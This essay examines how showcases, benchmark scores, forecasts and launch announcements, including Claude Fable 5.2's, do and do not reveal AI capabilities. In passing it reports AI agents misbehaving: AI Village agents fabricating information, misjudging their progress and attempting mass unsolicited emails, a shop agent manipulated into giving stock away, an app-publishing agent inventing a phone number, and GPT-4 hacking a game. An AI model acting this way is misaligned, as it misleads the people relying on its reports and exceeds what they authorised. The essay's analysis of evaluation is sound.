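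The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't download a finished compiler. But several C compilers are open source, and the model had probably seen their code in training. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler software LLVM, reviewed the result and was generally impressed. Lattner described AI coding as automating implementation, which makes design more important. The project fits that description, since people worked out long ago what a C compiler should do and how to build one.

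Carlini also listed the compiler's defects. Even with all its optimizations on, it produces slower programs than GCC does with optimizations off. It can't build every project. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable, so the demonstration video used GCC's. The code for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs must fit into 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took more than 60, so it calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults and mostly failed, because new features and repairs often broke something else.

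Users found problems that the test suites had missed. Kapoor and colleagues note a complaint that the compiler couldn't compile "hello world", the usual first program for beginners, without extra setup. A compiler that builds Linux in its developer's test environment may still fail on someone else's computer.

Carlini had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models, and comparing their results with the final success gives better evidence of progress than the success alone. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project, and Opus 4.6's compiler built Linux. The tests and tools may have improved along with the models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the models' contribution.

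### Cursor's browser

A few weeks before the compiler, the coding company Cursor demonstrated an even larger project. Wilson Lin, an engineer there, used hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 to build a web browser. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code in a week. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced that the browser "kind of works" in a post that drew more than six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

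In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) describes planning agents that divided the work into tasks, other agents that carried out the tasks, and a judge agent that decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents used trillions of tokens, compared with about two billion for the compiler. An AI judge is a weaker check than a test suite because it may accept work that a user would reject.

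Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), a repost of Willison's notes, mentions easily visible faults in the browser. A tab name was garbled, and the Google home page looked mostly right but had unstyled buttons and a huge stray plus sign. Browser developers also have a lot of help from public web standards and large public sets of tests that check whether a browser follows them. Willison called these tests "the cheat code". He had predicted that someone would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029.

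People disagreed sharply about both the browser and the compiler, and Kapoor and colleagues say this is because the developers didn't state clearly what they were measuring. Both projects are impressive evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined task, but they are less impressive as products. One user who built the browser with the standard script reported that its welcome page froze, and Kapoor and colleagues call the browser far from ready for real use. A critic who tries to browse with it and someone impressed by the week of unsupervised work can therefore both be right.

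The browser run shows that hundreds of agents could work on one program for a week and produce something that displays simple websites. The number of lines doesn't add to this evidence, because a million lines may contain a lot of repetition. Carlini had to assign one agent just to merge duplicate code in the compiler.

Success on such projects also doesn't show that agents can do all work of the same length. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that the browser and the compiler would each take a person weeks or months, although very long projects are hard to measure by one person's time. Cotra describes both as extremely well specified and thinks agents can handle much longer tasks when they are specified this well than when, as is usual, part of the job is to work out what someone wants.

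### Two results in mathematics

A mathematical proof is either correct or not, whereas people can argue about whether a program works well enough. If the proof is written in Lean, a computer can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. This removes most of the doubt about who checked the result, but it doesn't establish the other five facts.

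In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. For example, 100 points in a 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing give 180 such pairs. Erdős knew arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. Specifically, he conjectured that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. The model proved that this bound fails for some exponent above 1 at arbitrarily large n. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026).

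Nobody had published an answer in 80 years, so the model can't have copied one. The result shows that an AI system could find a mathematical idea that specialists had missed. It doesn't show how often the model would succeed on problems of similar difficulty. To estimate that, readers need to know how many problems were attempted. A FrontierMath score includes that number, and it later became known for OpenAI's October release of 372 results.

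OpenAI's next major result was more famous. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down. The proof shows that it can, with speeds becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version.

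The theorem assumes that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official problem allows. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved, with a great deal of help from AI, that a flow can also break down without such a force. Even a complete solution to a famous problem may therefore leave a natural related question open.

TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) puts the effort at 10,000 agents and 88 hours, which is vastly more than ordinary use. If all the agents ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. The result shows that OpenAI's system could solve the problem when run on this scale. Someone who gives a hard problem to one agent for an afternoon shouldn't expect anything similar, and the system wasn't available to the public.

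Whether the solution drew on existing work is disputed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported controversy on the day of the announcement. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

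The dispute doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, but it does affect what the proof shows about the system's ability. Mathematicians can spend years on approaches that lead nowhere, so even a hint that one approach works can save most of the search. A system that chose the approach by itself did something harder than a system that people pointed in the right direction, and checking the proof in Lean can't show which happened.

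### The Fields medallists' objection

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected to the use of famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (posted by Tao, 2026), they accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields. But they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding. A solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. If companies mass-produce answers and rush to announce them, nobody has time to work through them in this way or to credit earlier work properly.

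Solving a famous problem was a sign of progress in mathematics because people could rarely do it without understanding something new. The bar exam works for human lawyers for a similar reason. If a machine can reach an answer by another route, such as a vast search, it may solve the problem without any new insight. Its proof then shows that it can produce correct proofs of that difficulty, but not whether the proof contains ideas that people can use elsewhere.

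Tao had been one of the best-known optimists about AI in mathematics, and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, reports that Tao now sees companies racing to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. Willison quotes Tao as adding that good open problems are running out, and that even a rumour about someone's project can set off a massive AI effort to solve the problem first. Mathematicians may then stop sharing promising ideas. Using open problems as a benchmark uses up the problems and may discourage people from producing more.

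More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, but several mathematicians disagreed with it. Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, explained in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) that mathematicians differ in what drives them. Some work on problems in order to understand mathematics, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but doesn't want to tell the second group that their attitude is wrong. Gowers has had early access to OpenAI's models but has never taken money from the company.

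Two other replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that what counts as understanding has changed before. Nguyen would consider it a discovery in itself if celebrated problems turned out not to be very difficult for machines. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results. But Doğan points out that universities have rewarded mathematicians for output for decades, and writes that it would be strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing it.

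Nguyen's point about difficulty also limits what a showcase can prove. A problem's reputation, like FrontierMath's tiers, reflects what is hard for people. A machine that solves it may be extraordinarily able, or the problem may have suited a system with enough computing power. One success doesn't show which explanation is right, but a record of which other problems the same system solved and failed to solve could.

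### Public runs that include the failures

Some organizations let agents work in public for weeks or months and also publish what goes wrong. In February 2025 Anthropic began a livestream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The model made progress with little special software, but it spent nearly 80 hours stuck in one part of the game. Kapoor and colleagues say most children finish the whole game in about 25 hours. A short video of the model's best moments would have left out the time it spent stuck, which was the most informative part of the livestream.

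In June 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs started Project Vend, in which an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. The agent managed the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, but it lost nearly all its revenue through bad planning, false beliefs and excessive discounts. A later phase used newer models in several locations and, by Anthropic's account, made a profit every week. But when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* set out to manipulate the agent, they persuaded it to give everything away.

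The profit and the giveaway are both evidence about the newer agents. They could run a shop for customers who mostly wanted to buy things, but they couldn't withstand people trying to trick them. A showcase that reported only the weekly profits would have been accurate, but it would have misled anyone planning to open such a shop to the public. Andon Labs has since given another agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco, where its job includes hiring human staff.

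In AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025, several agents each have their own computer and share a group chat. They receive open-ended goals such as raising money for charity, organizing an event or finding subscribers for a newsletter. During 2025 they often made things up, misjudged how well they were doing and got stuck in unproductive loops. In some experiments they took actions nobody wanted, such as trying to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Agents from late 2025 did notably better on the recurring problems.

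Long runs like these contain hundreds of decisions, so observers can see which mistakes an agent repeats. But the decisions aren't independent tests. An agent that sets a bad pricing policy on the first day may lose money on every sale for weeks, and all those losses come from one mistake. The goals, models and surroundings also change over time, so a better result in a later phase doesn't come only from a better model.

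### From an anecdote to evidence

Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues call such tests open-world evaluations. These give an agent one or a few tasks in a real setting, usually ones that would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent runs into an incidental obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA. The evaluators study how the agent worked instead of calculating an average score. They aim to find the upper limit of what agents can do and to warn people about an ability before it becomes common.

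In its first test, the CRUX team asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The team decided in advance that the test would count as a success if the app appeared in the store. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in a widely used scaffold called OpenClaw, was told that it was in a test and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. The team had spent about eight hours preparing the agent's computer and accounts, and had made two practice runs that stopped short of contacting Apple.

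The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or faults in the test setup, such as a crash that required a restart. The agent caused the fifth by failing to find login details that the team had already given it. The run cost about $1,000, of which about $25 went on building and submitting the app. Nearly all the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

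Stated rules and logs make this result more useful than an announcement that an AI had published an app. The team had defined success beforehand, so it couldn't lower the standard after seeing the result. Readers can also decide which interventions should count, since the team recorded each one. Apple approved the app even though the agent had invented a phone number for the review form instead of asking for a real one. The logs showed this, but the team noticed it only in a later round of checking. The finished app also had a sound switch that didn't work.

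The team published the logs so that others could look for anything it had missed. Outside review matters because the log of a long run can contain hundreds of millions of tokens, far more than anyone can read. Teams need to be equally open about practice runs, which help remove faults in the setup but make a showcase misleading if a team quietly repeats them until one succeeds.

One success was enough to support the team's warning. The team told Apple about the result four weeks before publication, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. Spammers don't need a reliable agent, because even if only one submission in ten got past Apple's reviewers, each published app would cost only about $250 in model use.

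A software company would need to know much more before it relied on the agent. One success in one full attempt is compatible with almost any success rate above 5%, and success with a simple breathing app doesn't show how the agent would do with a complicated one. As with the toaster stories, one run per model also can't show which model is better. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the run didn't show how the agent would handle an objection.

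## What people conclude from scores and examples

Most people who follow AI see a few scores and examples and infer from them what else a model can do. Researchers can check these inferences by asking people for predictions and comparing them with what models do.

### Predicting one answer from another

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a survey that measured what people conclude from a single answer. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models.

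When the two questions were paired at random, the first answer usually did not change people's estimates. To collect more informative cases, Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick pairs likely to change people's minds. The trained model predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

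Some of the participants' conclusions were wrong. For example, Llama 2 70B correctly tracked the positions of football players through a series of swaps. This made participants more confident that it could solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Such mistakes matter because people choose what to use a model for. Suppose model A can do arithmetic but no calculus, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees A fail at calculus will give it only arithmetic and get no wrong answers. A user who sees B solve a multivariable problem may trust it with all three subjects, and if these are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong.

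Vafa and colleagues tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight of them, using BERT's predictions of what people would believe. A model scored well if these predicted beliefs matched which questions it got right and wrong. For users who rely on a model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. It still led when users required 90% confidence. When they required 99%, it came last with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, came first with 0.392.

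This reversal is small. At the 99% level, the formula gives wrong answers 99 times the weight of right ones, so the score is almost entirely the average doubt people would have about questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means people would give the model slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. That was true of all eight models, so people were about as overconfident in the weak ones as in GPT-4 on the questions each got wrong. GPT-4 probably came last because it got more of the first questions right, which raised people's confidence in its other answers. The comparison also used only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so another sample might have changed the order.

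The study covers models from 2023 and earlier, and its participants saw only one answer at a time. People who now use a model every day have seen hundreds of its answers. Vafa and colleagues expect that beliefs may change as people understand the models better.

### Whether models fail where people expect

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked whether people can rely on models for questions they consider easy. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical text-editing tasks. They used people's expectations to rate each item's difficulty as the percentage of people who would fail it.

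Models did worse on items that people rated as harder, so people's expectations were useful on average. But in most of the five areas, models made errors even on the easiest items. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest items right. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks.

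A benchmark score doesn't show which questions a model gets wrong. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly, but one fails on the hardest tenth and the other on a random tenth. A user who does the hardest tenth of the work themselves and gives the model the rest will get no errors from the first model and a 10% error rate from the second.

The early models often gave no usable answer, so users could at least see that they had failed. GPT-4 almost always answered, but it gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions that earlier models had left unanswered. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check models' outputs, the participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognize as difficult. They caught nearly all the errors only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where checking takes little effort.

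These results also come from older models. Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and warned that these might behave differently. A model that can use a calculator is unlikely to fail at "Add 3913 and 92", one of their examples of a baffling error. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. Since these are selected examples, they show that the failures still happened but not how often.

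In METR's tests, GPT-5 reliably passed some tasks that take people about two hours and reliably failed others. Knowing how hard a task is for people would therefore still leave a user unsure whether GPT-5 would fail it. METR did not measure what users expected or whether they noticed the failures.

### Forecasts stated in benchmark points

People also forecast how far scores will rise. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at UC Berkeley, ran a contest that paid cash prizes for accurate predictions about AI. One of its subjects was MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. According to AI Digest, the forecasters expected the best score to be 13% in 2022 and 21% in 2023, but the actual scores were about 50% and 70%. Forecasts made in 2022 were more accurate.

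Forecasters made similar errors more recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of predictions, including several that Todd had made after joining a forecasting panel called LEAP in August 2025. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. Some of the forecasts for the end of 2026 were:

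| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most about both benchmarks. The final FrontierMath result is not strictly comparable with the forecast, because Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026. But the best score had already passed 32% six months before the corrections.

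### Misjudging progress or misjudging the scale

Part of the error came from the percentage scale. Todd admits to not fully appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first two rises are 0.71 and 0.81, and the third is 0.20. Todd's rule of judging gains by their ratio is therefore roughly right for low scores, but it fails for high ones because a score of 60% can't double.

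The choice of scale can greatly change a forecast. Suppose a score rises from 5% to 10% in a year. A forecaster who expects it to rise five percentage points every year will predict 25% three years later, while one who expects the log-odds to keep rising at the same rate will predict 51%. Both forecasters assume steady progress without a new breakthrough.

The scale explains only some of the error on MATH. The forecasters expected a gain of 8 points in the second year, and the actual gain was 20, or 2.5 times as much. In log-odds, it was only 1.5 times the forecast. But the first year's error is large on any scale. The score was 50% instead of the forecast 13%, so the odds of a correct answer were nearly seven times as high as expected.

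Forecasters misjudged progress as well as the percentage scale. Forecasts that don't use percentages are a better test of this, and many of them also underestimated progress, including the revenue forecast, which was in dollars. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

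Todd gives two reasons for this. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. That doubt made the forecast worse, although it is usually sensible to doubt that a test score will carry over to something harder.

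The record doesn't show that every forecast about AI should be higher. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Todd also finds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The errors in the low forecasts aren't independent, because one unexpectedly fast trend would make all of those forecasts too low.

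### Whether a demonstration makes beliefs more accurate

A demonstration can change people's beliefs without making them more accurate. In their survey, Vafa and colleagues studied this on a small scale by showing people one answer and recording what they then expected. To study longer demonstrations in the same way, an organizer could ask viewers before and after the demonstration how often they expect the model to succeed at similar tasks, then run the model on those tasks.

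AI Digest's explainer, which includes the demonstration of GPT-4 hacking a rock-paper-scissors game, is meant to help readers "better understand AI's future". It describes what the models did but doesn't report whether readers' expectations became more accurate. Suppose the demonstration persuades viewers to raise their average estimate of GPT-4's success rate on similar hacking tasks from 10% to 70%. If the true rate is 20%, their error grows from 10 points to 50. If the true rate is 80%, it falls from 70 points to 10.

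AI Digest's warning that it had cherry-picked a success probably makes some viewers more cautious in their conclusions. A test of this kind could compare people who see the demonstration with the warning to people who see it without the warning.

### The scores in the launch of Claude Fable 5.2

A company's launch announcement usually combines scores, customers' statements and showcases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, introduced one underlying model under two names. Fable is open to all users and has safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. These are some of the scores from the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

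| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1% | 32.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robot) | 64.9% | 27.6% | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work), marked by rubric | 66.1% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 52.0% |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo rating | 1785 | 1669 | 1800 | 1569 |

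Gangwar (2026) concluded in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable 5.2 "performs much better than any Anthropic model released before it". On FrontierCode, it is 16.7 points ahead of Fable 5.1 but only 3.6 ahead of Opus 5.5, which was already on sale. The robotics gain is large compared with either model, but the robot is simulated and Anthropic ran the test itself.

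The two AA-Briefcase rows show that the order of two models can depend on the scoring rule. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 4.9 points when the work is scored against a rubric, but trails by 15 Elo points when judges compare the finished work. A 15-point deficit means Fable 5.2 wins about 48% of comparisons, so the two are nearly equal on that measure. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work.

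The Remote Labor Index result is stronger evidence of improvement. The percentages match 99 of 240 projects for Fable 5.2 and 43 for Fable 5.1, a gap of almost six standard errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, writes that this alone establishes that the model can do tasks that were previously impossible. That is plausible, but the totals don't prove it. The other three models in the table passed 43, 51 and 50 projects, or 144 in all, so together they could already have passed all 99. A list of the projects each model passed would show whether they did. Fable 5.2 still failed 141 projects.

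Some numbers in the Fable 5.2 column belong to Mythos 5.2. One is a 76.3% score on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test on which the table lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61%. According to a footnote, the two companies' scores come from different tasks, so the 15-point difference doesn't show how the models compare on the same test. Most Fable users also wouldn't get Mythos's abilities in this field, because the safeguards send many cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model.

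*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that outside professional testers of that earlier version couldn't readily tell whether the advertised model or a weaker one had answered. A chart in the paper puts the rate of fallback to a weaker model on one benchmark at 100%. Anthropic says its Fable 5.2 scores include the effect of the safeguards unless marked otherwise.

Readers can also misunderstand the price. Gangwar's headline mentions "a lower price", and Anthropic did cut the price per token by 20%. But the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and using 25% more would cancel the saving. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* ranks the model, at maximum effort, as the most expensive per task of 73 models. It produced almost four times as much text as the median model. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable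 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) concludes that the model is worth using only at high effort. Most of the scores in Anthropic's table come from each model's highest setting, so a user who chooses a cheaper setting may not get the same results.

### Its customer statements and showcases

Customers' statements describe real work, so they appeal to readers who distrust benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz, early customers said that Mythos 5.2 solves problems other models can't and understands what people intend. The headline of TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* quotes a more specific comparison, to a senior rank at technology companies. The comparison describes how working with the model feels. Before concluding that the model could do that job, a reader would need to know which tasks the person gave it, how often it failed and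 who corrected the mistakes.

A company also chooses which statements to publish. If 200 organizations try a model before its release and 20 are delighted, the company can print 20 enthusiastic quotations, even if the other 180 found the model no better than the one they already had.

Anthropic's announcement opens by saying that the new models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. This opening list doesn't include the number of attempts, the cost or the amount of human help. Three working devices would suggest that the models design reliably if they made only three designs, but not if they made 100 and someone had to build and test them to find the ones that worked.

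The black-hole results are evidence that the models can do original work in theoretical physics, if the solutions are correct. But a reader outside the field can't tell whether specialists had worked on these two problems for decades or had hardly looked at them.

In the Fermat example, the model formalized a proof rather than discovering one. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995. Formalizing means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean and filling in every step that mathematicians leave out. Anthropic had also done this before. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes a complete computer-checked proof, published in September, that dozens of agents wrote in 11 days. Going from 11 days to 30 hours is nearly a ninefold reduction in time, but it reflects a similar improvement in the model only if both runs used similar numbers of agents and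 the second couldn't draw on the first.

Anthropic's robotics showcase video shows real robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solving a puzzle cube, unscrewing a bottle cap and drawing a picture. It shows only successes. The RoboDojo score partly makes up for this because it also counts failures, but it comes from a simulated robot, so a reader who combines the two still doesn't know how often a real robot would unscrew the cap.
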